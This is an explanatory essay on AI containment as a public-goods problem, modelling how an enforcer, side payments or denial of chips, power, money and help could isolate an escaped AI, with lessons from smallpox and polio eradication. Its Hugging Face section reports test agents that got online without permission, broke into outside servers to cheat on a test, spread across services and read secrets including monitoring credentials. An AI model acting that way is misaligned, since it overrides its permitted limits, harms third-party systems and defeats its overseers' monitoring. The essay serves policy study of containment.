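# Turning AI containment from a weakest-link into a best-shot problem through an enforcer

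## What are weakest-link and best-shot problems, and which is AI containment?

A weakest-link problem is a shared task in which the party that does least determines the result for everyone. In a best-shot problem, the party that does most determines the result, so one capable party is enough. Economists use the two terms to classify public goods. If an AI system escapes human control, people will probably try to isolate it by cutting off the computers, power, money and help it depends on. That may fail if even one party keeps supplying them, which would make containment a weakest-link problem. Health officials trying to eradicate a disease and governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have dealt with similar problems by strengthening the weakest parties, paying reluctant ones, or relying on a power strong enough to act alone.

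### Public goods and three ways of adding up effort

Nobody can keep others from enjoying a public good, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, lists clean air and disease eradication among the purest global examples. The usual problem with such goods is free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. If a country will get clean air whoever pays for it, its government has a reason to let the neighbors pay, and if enough governments reason that way, there is too little clean air. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the same reasoning to AI companies. A company bears the whole cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do too little.

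How bad the free riding gets depends on how the contributions combine. The textbook assumption is that they add up, but since the early 1980s economists have also considered two other rules. In what follows, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of the n parties, and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets.

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Neighbors collect money for a playground, and a dollar buys the same amount of swing whoever gives it.
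- Minimum, or weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The street door of an apartment building protects the residents only as well as the most careless of them uses it. A burglar needs one person who props the door open, or who buzzes in a stranger with a good story.
- Maximum, or best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). A party of lost hikers needs one phone with a signal, and a second phone adds nothing.

Suppose a hundred parties can each contribute one unit, and ninety-nine do. The group gets 99 percent of the possible benefit under the sum rule, all of it under the maximum rule, and none of it under the minimum rule.

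Among parties who want the good, free riding is milder under the minimum rule than under the sum rule. A party that does less than the others reduces the good for everyone, including itself, so it gains little by leaving the job to someone else. This may explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when one person's failure could doom the whole group. Free riding is worse under the maximum rule, because once one party has acted, everyone else's effort is wasted, so each has a reason to wait.

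This result holds only if each party wants the good, knows what to do and is able to do it, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. Knowing that the outcome depends on its effort will not persuade a party that profits from the opposite outcome, or help one that lacks the staff or doesn't know anything is wrong. A holdout is a party that does not meet the common standard, through inability, ignorance or refusal. Weakest-link efforts fail mostly because of holdouts rather than ordinary free riding.

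### What each kind of good asks of governments

Barrett's book, also called *Why Cooperate?*, sorts global public goods into five classes by what states must do to get them. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces these classes. Barrett calls the best-shot rule "single best effort."

| Class | What it needs from states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One state or coalition must do the job, and states may have to settle who pays. | Asteroid defense, stopping an outbreak at its source |
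| Weakest link | Every state must reach a minimum standard. | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials |
| Aggregate effort | States must together do enough, and rich ones must help poor ones pay. | Climate change mitigation, protecting the ozone layer |
| Mutual restraint | Every state must refrain from doing something. | Non-use of nuclear weapons, nonproliferation |
| Coordination | States must all follow the same standard. | Measurement of time, rules for oil tankers |

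Whether a small country's contribution matters depends on the public good. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate, but eradicating polio requires every country to cooperate.

Barrett expects enforcement to be hard for most weakest-link goods and normally easy for single best efforts. This is most of the appeal of turning a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one, since a power that can do the job alone doesn't need to coerce anyone into contributing. But it may still prefer that someone else do the job, as Anomaly points out about single best efforts. Anomaly also faults Barrett for ignoring a similar problem with weakest-link goods. Rich countries have a reason to strengthen the weak states on which eradication depends, but each also has a reason to leave that work to the others.

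Mutual restraint problems are easy to confuse with weakest-link problems, because one defector can ruin the outcome in either. Barrett classifies nuclear nonproliferation as mutual restraint, though a single new nuclear state can do much of the damage that a weak link would. The practical difference is that restraint requires no money or skill, while meeting a minimum standard takes both. Isolating an AI seems to require restraint from hosts tempted to shelter it and security improvements from hosts with poor security.

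### What a rogue AI needs, and who supplies it

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It need not be hostile or especially clever. Containment here means isolating a rogue AI by denying it what it needs to keep running and spreading. Engineers also use the word for the closed environment, often called a sandbox, in which a company tests a model. If a sandbox fails, containment in the first sense may become necessary.

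Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers. Companies are therefore working on ways to shut off the resources an AI uses. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work. An operator can use it on one agent or on a whole company account, but someone else controls the shutdown of agents outside that account.

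An essential input is something the AI cannot do without. The main ones, with the parties that supply them, are these:

- Chips. Cloud companies, AI developers, universities, governments and many ordinary firms own the specialized processors on which large models run.
- Electricity. It comes from utilities and from generators that data centers own.
- Network access. Internet providers supply the connection, and thousands of online services supply the accounts, storage and relays that make it useful.
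- Money. Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges move it, and any customer who buys the AI's work is a source of it.
- Human help. Employees, contractors and sympathizers can give it, and so can people who believe they are dealing with another person.

An AI system stops if it lacks any one of these inputs, so the people trying to contain it can pick the easiest one to deny and ignore the rest. But the AI can get each input from any supplier, so denying it an input requires every supplier to refuse. If r is how firmly a given supplier refuses, the strength of the containment is the maximum over inputs of the minimum over suppliers of r. Containment is therefore a best-shot problem across inputs and a weakest-link problem across the suppliers of each input.

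A host is a state, company or person whose machines or services a rogue AI could use, with or without the host's knowledge. Hosts are dangerous to containment because they bundle the inputs an AI needs. A data center rents out chips, electricity and a network connection in one contract, so a single data center open to the AI can undo refusals by suppliers of each input. The AI keeps running whether the host is a government that hopes to use it against a rival, a firm that never checks its logs, or a firm that has rented machines to what looks like an ordinary customer.

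Requiring every host to succeed is demanding, even when each one is reliable. If 200 hosts each have a 99 percent chance of keeping the AI out, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 200 succeed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Under a sum rule, the same hosts would achieve, on average, 99 percent of what they set out to do.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest real case so far happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models were not meant to have internet access but got online anyway. On July 11 and 12, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to cheat on the test. No human had told them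 to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was one of several unwitting hosts. The agents had already gained access to an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In updates to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also entered one account on each of four other services, relaying traffic through one account and storing data in another.

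Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on July 16, when the company still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI took much longer to work out what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the agents were back online by July 8. An alert on July 19 finally led to a full investigation. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on July 21.

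The decisive alert came 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access and eight days after the Hugging Face break-in began. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

Both companies changed their practices. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in part of its training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, according to EconoTimes'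 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, and it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It had paused again from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges more than 80 escapes by the company's agents (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Anthropic and Meta have both said that some of their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

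The incident was an easy test of containment. The outside hosts ran the agents' code and held their data, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, ever left the company. OpenAI was therefore the most important host, and it could end the episode by stopping its own test runs. Hugging Face could only have thrown the agents out, leaving them free to try somewhere else. If a copy of the model had been running on a stranger's machines, OpenAI would have been in roughly the same position as Hugging Face, and a 35-second stop order would not have affected the copy. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

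### Where the weakest-link label fits badly

For a large model, the minimum rule can give a veto only to hosts able to run it, which takes specialized processors with a lot of memory and fast links between them. The refusal of a smaller host, such as the owner of an old laptop, changes very little, so it resembles Monaco's carbon emissions more than Monaco's polio cases. The cutoff may still be lower than one would hope. When Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyze the attack, the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, a capable model that anyone can download, on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face is far smaller than the large cloud providers, and many organizations own comparable equipment. Small hosts might also pool their machines, though the model would run more slowly, and their contributions would then add up as they do under the sum rule.

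Hosts above the cutoff also differ in capacity. A data center with ten thousand processors could run many copies of a model that a university cluster could barely run once. Under a strict minimum rule, the data center's refusal achieves nothing if the university still accepts the AI. But partial refusal does help, because an AI confined to one university cluster can do less, earn less and hide less easily than one with access to a commercial cloud. If the aim is to limit damage, the largest hosts matter most, and the few percent that don't refuse may be tolerable. Ending the AI's operation for good requires every adequate host to refuse.

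Whether containment is a weakest-link problem also depends on timing. Barrett counts stopping an outbreak at its source as a single best effort and eradicating the disease as a weakest-link good, although the pathogen may be the same. An AI whose only copy sits on its developer's machines is like the outbreak at its source, because the developer can deal with it alone. Once copies are running elsewhere, the task looks more like eradication. The weakest-link label therefore fits best when a rogue AI has already spread, the aim is to shut it down completely, and only hosts big enough to run it are counted.

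### How others have classified AI safety

Earlier work mostly classifies a different good, the making of safe AI. In 2016, AI Impacts wrote about "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligence used for everyone's benefit, and assumed that governments would lead its development. It classed the technical problem of controlling such a system as a single best effort, like asteroid defense, because one successful project could solve it for everyone. It classed the political problem as mutual restraint, because each government would have to refrain from seizing the benefits for itself. That division is still useful, though companies have done most of the building. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, likewise distinguishes AI problems that depend mainly on one actor's effort from those that need many actors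 to contribute.

Blomquist and colleagues find all three contribution rules within AI safety. Shared standards for assessing safety are an aggregate effort. Research breakthroughs, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, are best shots. Basic safety capacity and monitoring are weakest-link problems because unsafe work in one place can endanger everybody, so Blomquist and colleagues want them in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. This category is the closest to containment, and they compare it to disease surveillance. They also warn that calling safety everyone's job can dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems.

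The same paper draws on economist Mancur Olson's older idea of a "privileged group", whose members have enough resources, and enough to gain, to provide a public good whatever anyone else does. It suggests that great powers might treat AI safety this way, but warns that powers acting separately could also speed up the race among themselves. For containment, such a power would have to be an enforcer, not just a generous contributor. An enforcer can make up for or override the failures of holdouts without their consent, even when they are hosting the AI on purpose. Can one strong party's effort replace the missing effort of the weakest?

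## How could an enforcer turn a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one?

A strong party can make up for the weakest parties by adding its own effort wherever theirs falls short. How close this comes to a best-shot problem depends mostly on how many such places there are and whether the strong party needs permission to act in them.

### The cost of filling the gaps

Start from the minimum rule, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), and let an enforcer add an amount tᵢ to whatever party i contributes. The group then gets:

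X = min(x₁ + t₁, …, xₙ + tₙ)

To raise X to some standard S, the enforcer has to close the gap S − xᵢ at every party below the standard, and it can ignore everyone else. If one unit of effort at party i costs the enforcer cᵢ, the bill is:

C(S) = Σ cᵢ × max(0, S − xᵢ)

The unit cost of the same work depends on whether the owner cooperates. Checking a data center's logs, for example, is cheap if the owner lets the enforcer in but very expensive if the owner posts guards.

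Suppose there are ten parties and the standard is 10. Eight parties contribute 10, one contributes 4 and one contributes nothing. Together they put in 84 units of effort and get X = 0. The gaps are 6 and 10, so if the enforcer needs one unit of effort to close each unit of the gap, it can bring everyone up to standard with 16 units. This is worthwhile because the other 84 units achieve nothing without them.

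But the enforcer has to find both holdouts. If it lifts the party at 4 and overlooks the party at 0, X stays at 0 and the money is wasted. If it lifts the party at 0 and overlooks the other, X rises only to 4, which it could have achieved by giving the weakest party just 4 units. A modest standard also takes much less effort than an ambitious one. Each of the first four units of X takes one unit of effort, each of the next six takes two because the enforcer must lift two parties at once, and each unit above 10 would take ten.

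Resistance affects the enforcer's total cost more than the size of the gap does. If the party at 4 welcomes help at a cost of 1 per unit, and the party at 0 resists, raising the cost there to 5 per unit, bringing both to 10 costs 6 + 50 = 56. If the enforcer cannot get into the resisting party at any price, X stays at 0 however much it spends elsewhere.

This assumes a strict minimum rule, but Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that strict cases are uncommon among real international problems. Under their softer "weaker-link" rule, the smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones still help. In one of their numerical examples, two parties giving one unit each produce a benefit of 4, while one party giving two units alone produces 3. Their real examples include protecting a computer network against viruses. Under this rule, an enforcer that misses a holdout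 loses only part of its return. The weaker-link rule fits the case of an AI left with only one small cluster.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The formula leaves out how the enforcer gets the extra effort out of each place, and that depends on why the party falls short.

A party may be willing to meet the standard but unable to. The remedy is capacity building, which means giving it the equipment, skills or staff it needs. A host that doesn't know a rogue AI is using its machines also falls into this category, though it may only need to be told.

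A party may be able to meet the standard but reluctant, because doing so costs it more than it expects to gain. The enforcer can then offer a side payment, which is money or another benefit given in return for compliance. The size of the payment depends on how much the party would lose by complying. If compliance costs it 10 and its share of the benefit is worth 7, a payment of 3 is enough, which is less than the enforcer would spend doing the job itself. If complying would also end the 20 it earns by renting machines to the AI, the payment has to rise to 23.

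Or a party may refuse, perhaps because its government thinks the AI will be useful against a rival. If no affordable payment will change its mind, the only option left is force, which here means anything done without consent, from seizing machines to disabling them remotely.

Using the wrong remedy can make things worse. Giving new servers to a government that is sheltering an AI helps it shelter the AI. Raiding a clinic whose server has been hacked achieves no more than sending a technician would. Holdouts also have reasons to hide why they aren't complying. To get free equipment, a reluctant party can claim it can't afford to comply, and one that has already decided to refuse can spend months haggling over a payment.

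Another weakness of side payments is that the last holdout can demand a high price. Suppose the enforcer in the ten-party example values success at 30 and has already spent 6 on the party at 4. The party at 0 would comply for 10, but it can ask for almost 30, because without it the enforcer gets nothing and the 6 is gone either way. The enforcer can protect itself by making every payment conditional on everyone's compliance. The ability to use force can also lower the price of a deal, even if the enforcer never uses it. If overriding the holdout would cost 15, the holdout cannot hope for much more than 15.

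Only force removes a holdout's veto. Any party can refuse money or equipment, so a donor that can offer nothing else still faces a weakest-link problem, although with better odds. The definition of an enforcer should therefore include the ability to act without the holdout's consent, even for an enforcer that mostly pays and equips others.

### When helping the weak is in the donor's own interest

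*International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) examines when a donor that cares only about its own welfare should give money to a poorer country. In the model, the donor moves first. It decides how much to give and how much to spend directly on the public good, knowing how the recipient will respond.

The effect of a gift from one country to another depends on how their contributions to the good combine. Under the sum rule, if both countries contribute and produce the good equally efficiently, a gift leaves both where they started, because the recipient spends more on the good and the donor spends less by the same amount. Under the maximum rule, where only the largest contribution counts, the donor does best to give nothing. It is richer and will make the larger contribution anyway, so it doesn't benefit from whatever the recipient adds.

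Under the minimum rule, a gift can leave both countries better off, but it doesn't always. Suppose a unit of the good costs a dollar and the recipient spends a share s of each extra dollar on it. To raise X by one unit, the donor must give 1/s dollars and spend one more dollar at home, because its own contribution has to match the new level. The gift benefits the donor only if it values another unit of the good at more than 1 + 1/s dollars. That threshold is 3 dollars if the recipient spends half of the gift on the good, and 11 dollars if it spends a tenth.

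Donors would like to raise s by insisting on how the recipient spends the money. Jayaraman and Kanbur point out that this requires a contract with penalties, and a donor that cares about the people in the recipient country may be unwilling to impose them.

Giving the good itself, say a team of engineers instead of a check, often doesn't get around this. If a country was about to hire two security engineers and receives two as a gift, it can hire none and spend the salaries on roads. A gift in kind constrains the recipient only when it exceeds what the recipient would have spent on the good anyway. In a 2002 model of two countries, Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler found that cash may even leave both better off than aid in kind, provided the two produce the good equally efficiently. That condition probably fails for containment, because a large cloud company can detect an intruder far more cheaply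 than a small host can.

In *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) tested the question on 140 students in New Zealand. The students played 30 rounds in fixed pairs, one as a rich country and one as a poor one, with 10 units of wealth between them. In each round they could first give to each other. Some pairs could give only cash, some could only contribute directly to the partner's side of the public good, and some could do either. Each player then decided how much of their remaining wealth to contribute, and the smaller of the two total contributions set the level of the public good for both.

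The rich player could earn more by giving units to the poor player. Under large inequality, the rich player started with 8.25 units and the poor player with 1.75. Without aid, the two could reach a level of at most 1, which paid the rich player 19 points and the poor player 9. If the rich player gave the poor player 3 units, they could reach a level of 3, which paid 27 and 25.

Over the last 20 rounds, pairs with large inequality averaged a level of 2.77 with aid in kind and 2.46 with cash, partly because poor players kept more of the cash. Under small inequality, where the rich player had 6.25 units and the poor player 3.75, cash did better, at 2.42 against 2.20. Pairs using cash wasted less effort on unmatched contributions. When rich players had a choice, they preferred giving in kind in both settings, even where cash worked better.

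If the results carry over, a host with almost no defenses should get equipment and staff, while one that is nearly good enough should get money. But the experiment paired students who both wanted the public good, so it applies to parties that are unable to contribute enough and perhaps to reluctant ones, not to those that refuse.

With more than two parties, somebody also has to organize the payments. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) studies agreements that any member can leave at will. Parties that are alike don't need an agreement, because the minimum rule already gives them the same aims. Unequal parties do need one, and it fails unless members pay each other. With payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can last. It tends to last when most parties would do little on their own and a few would do a lot, but those also tend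 to be the cases with the least to gain. The ten-party example is the opposite case, with eight strong parties and two weak ones, so its parties would probably gain a great deal from an agreement but have trouble keeping it together.

How a group divides the gains may also matter. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) found in experiments that bargaining over the shared gains improves coordination, possibly because a member who contributed little can expect the others to hold out for a larger share.

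### Twenty small jobs or one large one

An enforcer that stops holdouts one at a time takes over the other parties' jobs but still faces a weakest-link problem, because it has to succeed with every holdout. Suppose there are 20 holdouts, and the enforcer has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of stopping all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. With three holdouts, the chance is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all 20, the enforcer would need about a 99.7 percent chance of stopping each one.

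The enforcer's chances are better than these figures if it can try again. With two independent attempts at each holdout, its chance per holdout rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and its chance of stopping all 20 returns to about 95 percent. For this to work, the enforcer must notice each failure, and the AI must not find new hosts in the meantime. OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in 2026, which is a reason to doubt that an enforcer would notice its failures. Failures may also share a cause, such as a blind spot in the enforcer's detection method. They would then tend to occur together, which improves the chance of stopping all 20 but makes a second attempt with the same method less useful.

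Compare an act that works everywhere at once, like deflecting an asteroid. If it has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance is 95 percent whether there are three holdouts or three thousand. Writing E for the level of protection that the act secures, the group gets:

X = max(min(x₁, …, xₙ), E)

This is a true best-shot problem because the holdouts' contributions stop affecting the outcome once E exceeds the smallest of them. Filling gaps one by one has the same result if every attempt succeeds, but it is still a weakest-link task, even though one party does it alone.

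If the only copy of a rogue AI is running on its developer's machines, the developer could contain it in a single act by switching them off. Another such act would be cutting off supply at a chokepoint, a stage controlled by so few parties that one or a few of them can block it. A hidden command that stopped every copy would also work, if one existed and the AI couldn't remove it.

Relying on a single act of enforcement has a drawback even when the act is reliable. Jayaraman and Kanbur's result for the maximum rule implies that a power able to contain an AI alone has no selfish reason to strengthen anyone else. If its act fails, containment again depends on the weakest host, whose defenses nobody has been funding.

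### Which input to deny

The enforcer can change the number of holdouts by choosing which essential input to target. The right choice depends on whether the AI has to find all its inputs in one place.

Suppose for simplicity that the AI needs only computing power and money, and that three countries each have data centers and banks. Each group gets a score from 0 to 10 for how firmly it refuses the AI.

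| | Data centers | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 2 |
| Country B | 3 | 10 |
| Country C | 6 | 9 |

If the AI can combine inputs from different countries, it can run on machines in B and keep its money in A. The weakest refusal is 3 for data centers and 2 for banks. Since the AI needs both, containment equals the higher of the two, which is 3. If it has to get both in the same country, it faces a refusal of 10 in A, 10 in B and 9 in C. It will choose C, so containment is 9, even though the three countries have the same laws and guards as before.

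In general, let rⱼₖ be how firmly host j refuses input k. Containment is then:

- maxₖ minⱼ rⱼₖ if the AI can combine inputs from different hosts.
- minⱼ maxₖ rⱼₖ if it needs every input at one site.

The second value is never smaller than the first, because an AI that can shop around has every option a confined one has.

The enforcer's costs also depend on whether the AI can combine inputs from different countries. Suppose the enforcer wants to raise containment to 10, and each unit costs 1. If the AI must find everything in one country, the enforcer can choose a different input to deny in each country, and here it only needs to add one unit to the banks in C. If the AI can combine inputs, the enforcer must deny the same input everywhere. Closing the data centers costs 7 + 4 = 11, and closing the banks costs 8 + 1 = 9, so the banks are the better target even though they include the weakest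 refusal. Closing the data centers in B and the banks in A would cost 15, and the AI could still get both inputs in C.

A real AI would fall somewhere between the two cases. The chips that run a large model need electricity and fast connections at the same site, while money and human help can come from anywhere. Containment then equals either the one-site value for chips, electricity and connections or the combined value for money and help, whichever is larger. The AI may also be able to split some of its technical needs across several outside services, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident.

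The number of holdouts can therefore matter more than how hard each one is to stop. Suppose one input has 20 holdouts, and the enforcer has a 95 percent chance of stopping each. Another has only three, but the enforcer's chance of stopping each is 80 percent. The second input is still the better target, because the chance of stopping all three is about 51 percent (0.8³), against 36 percent for stopping all 20. The enforcer needs to succeed with only one input, so if it can go after both, and the two campaigns succeed or fail independently, its chance of success is about 69 percent.

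### What the conversion does to incentives

Under the minimum rule alone, any party that wants the good has a reason to do its share, but an enforcer that promises to fill every gap removes that reason. If each of the eight full contributors in the ten-party example cuts its effort from 10 to 8, the total gap doubles from 16 to 32. If all ten parties stop contributing, the enforcer has to supply 100.

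In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, when aid is in kind and inequality is large, the pair does best if the rich player pays for the poor player's entire contribution and the poor player keeps all 1.75 units. Since both players gain, that may be acceptable. It becomes a problem if parties that could do the work start to act as if they can't, because a host that expects free equipment has a reason to wait for it. Force is better in this one respect, since expecting a raid gives a host a reason to improve its security.

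The strong parties have their own reason to wait. If several of them can fill the gaps, their contributions at each holdout add up, so each would prefer that the others contribute. How serious this problem is depends on how much each party values success. If each of the eight strong parties values it at 10, none will spend 16 alone, though together they value it at 80 and should be willing to share the expense. If each values it at 30, any of them would gain by acting alone, as in Mancur Olson's privileged group, but each would still prefer that another member did it.

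That second case can fail, and failure becomes more likely as the number of capable parties grows. Suppose k parties could each do the whole job at cost c, and each gains b if anybody does it. They decide simultaneously, without talking. Let q be the chance that any one of them stays out. A party is indifferent between acting and staying out when the cost of acting equals the expected benefit it would lose by staying out, so c = b × qᵏ⁻¹. If c is half of b, two parties each stay out half the time, and nobody acts 25 percent of the time. With five parties, nobody acts about 42 percent of the time.

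Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play under the sum, minimum (weakest-link) and maximum (best-shot) rules, either moving in turn or submitting sealed bids at the same time. When players moved in turn, free riding was least under the minimum rule and greatest under the maximum rule, as the theory predicts. With sealed bids, players made only partial progress toward the ideal outcome, and the group got too little of the weakest-link good, probably because nobody wants to contribute more than a partner whose choice they can't see.

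In a later experiment, reported in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002), 126 students played 14 rounds in changing pairs, under either the maximum rule or one of two versions of the sum rule. Under the maximum rule, which makes the game best-shot, the first player could commit to giving nothing. The second player's most profitable reply was then to buy eight units alone, which left the first player with $1.14 and the second with $0.35. In the last five rounds, 61 percent of best-shot games ended this way. The equivalent lopsided result occurred in 17 percent of sum-rule games when players moved in turn, and in 1 percent when they moved at the same time.

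The best-shot pairs still averaged 7.33 units of the good over those rounds, slightly more than the pairs in either sum game. The maximum rule mostly changed who provided it. Andreoni and colleagues explain that players resist an unfair result when a fairer one would also leave the disadvantaged player better off. Under the maximum rule, the smaller contribution is wasted, so the second player had little to gain from holding out for a fairer deal.

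That is mildly good news for an enforcer scheme, since a capable party may do the job even while it resents the others. But the second player in the experiment had advantages that a government might lack. It knew that the first player had given nothing and that nobody else would contribute, and it lost nothing by waiting. Governments facing a rogue AI would have no agreed order for acting, and the AI could spread to new hosts while each government waited for the others to act.

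Arce and Sandler call the underlying difficulty the "curse of symmetry." When parties are alike, nothing distinguishes the one that should bear the burden. They suggest using a signal that everyone can see, such as an alliance's rule about whose turn it is. In the game with two equal parties, such a signal eliminates the 25 percent chance that neither acts, and neither gains by ignoring it. The parties have to agree on the signal before any of them knows whether it will bear the burden.

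## How did disease eradication handle countries that could not or would not take part?

Campaigns to eradicate diseases have dealt with holdouts mainly by giving them vaccine, equipment, staff and money, and by lobbying their leaders. They have rarely used force, and only where a national government allowed it. These methods ended smallpox in 1977 but have not yet ended polio, which governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate by 2000.

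### Why the last country may not finish the job

Eliminating a disease means stopping its spread in one country, and eradicating it means stopping its spread everywhere, for good. How hard this is depends partly on R₀, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6. If five people in six are immune, a case of polio leads on average to only one more, and if slightly more are immune, the disease dies out. Call the share of people that a country must vaccinate p*. Then:

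p* = 1 − 1/R₀

The share of people who must be immune to stop sustained spread is about 83 percent for polio. For measles, whose R₀ can be more than twice as high, it can be 92 percent or more.

In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), Barrett builds a model of eradication on this formula. If the disease circulates permanently in n countries, and country i vaccinates a share pᵢ of its people, eradication requires:

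min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ p*

One country at 70 percent can therefore keep polio going even if all the others reach 95.

The model can have two stable outcomes, meaning that no country gains by departing from either alone. In one, every country vaccinates to a moderate level and lives with the disease. It would be a poor investment for one country to eliminate the disease alone, because travelers would keep bringing it back and the country could never stop vaccinating. In the other, every country reaches p*, the disease dies out, and they can all stop vaccinating. Where both outcomes are possible and governments prefer the second, they only need to agree to reach p* together. Each then has a reason to keep its word, as long as it trusts the others to keep theirs.

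Sometimes, though, the second outcome isn't stable, even when eradication would benefit the world as a whole. The last country to eliminate the disease frees everyone else from it, but considers only its own benefit. In Barrett's model, an unvaccinated person's risk depends on infections at home and abroad, so as other countries eliminate the disease, the last country becomes safer without doing anything and has less to gain from eliminating it too.

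Suppose eliminating a disease would cost the last infected country 30. With no more infections arriving from abroad, the disease costs that country only 20, so it would rather live with it. Elimination would let the other countries save 500 by ending their vaccination programs. The world would gain 490 overall, but the last country would lose 10. A side payment of a little over 10 would be enough to persuade it to eliminate the disease, unless it held out for more.

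This qualifies the idea that free riding is mild in weakest-link problems. Even if every country wants eradication, the last one may not want it enough to pay for its own part. Barrett concludes that some eradication campaigns need international enforcement, which is usually weak. Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi (2015) reviewed 43 economic papers in *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* and likewise found that countries will have chances to free-ride and will need incentives or penalties. Barrett's model assumes that all countries are alike, but the last countries to eliminate a disease have usually been poor, at war or both, so elimination probably costs them more than the model implies.

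### Who paid for smallpox eradication

The member governments of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed unanimously in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but they gave the campaign little money. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and five in the field working specifically on smallpox, according to *Lessons and Benefits* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign.

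A serious campaign began in January 1967 under D. A. Henderson, who co-wrote that history. Smallpox was then endemic in 31 countries and territories with more than a billion people, and it killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of them a year. WHO's members gave the campaign $2.4 million for its first year, or about $50,000 for each country that needed a program. Barrett notes that the budget passed by only two votes.

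Rich countries had a lot to gain from eradication, because they no longer had endemic smallpox but still vaccinated in case somebody brought it in. In 1968, this cost the United States about $150 million, mostly for the vaccinations and the work people missed because of them. All international spending on the campaign from 1967 to 1979 came to $98 million, so the United States would have gained by paying the whole international bill alone, as in Olson's privileged group. It was the largest donor, but gave only about $25 million. Fenner and colleagues cite an estimate that it saves that much every 26 days.

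Barrett puts the benefits of eradication at about 90 times the costs. Yet for the first seven years, total cash donations came to less than $200,000 a year, partly because the failure of an earlier campaign against malaria had made donors wary. Money was still short when success was close. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, quotes a memo that Henderson wrote in February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases. He wrote that the money for Bangladesh would run out at the end of March, and the money for Ethiopia in April or May.

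The countries with smallpox paid the most, about $200 million. WHO's regular budget supplied $34 million of the international money. After the United States, the largest national donors were Sweden, with nearly $16 million, and the Soviet Union, with nearly $9 million. The Soviet figure understates the country's contribution because the accounts valued donated vaccine at about half of what it cost to make. Between 1958 and 1979, the Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses, compared with more than 190 million from the United States.

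### What WHO did inside weak states

WHO had about 50 people working on smallpox in 1967 and later a little over 100, alongside tens of thousands of national staff. The WHO staff tested vaccine, trained vaccinators, tracked outbreaks and carried new methods from one country to the next. The most useful worked in the field with local counterparts. WHO encouraged advisers to quit the program if they rarely left the capital.

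Capacity building worked quickly, even in places that looked hopeless. In western and central Africa, governments paid their own staff, the United States supplied almost everything else, and WHO covered small costs such as fuel and vehicle repairs. The 21 countries there included some of the world's poorest and most heavily infected, but 17 were free of smallpox within two years.

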